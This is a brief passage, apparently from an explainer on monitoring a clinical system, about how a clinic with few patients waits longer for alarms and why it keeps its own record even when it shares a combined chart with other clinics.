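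A clinic with only ten patients a day would wait four times as long for each alarm. It could share a chart with other clinics that use the same version of the system, but each clinic would also need to keep its own record, because a problem at one clinic might not show up in the combined results.
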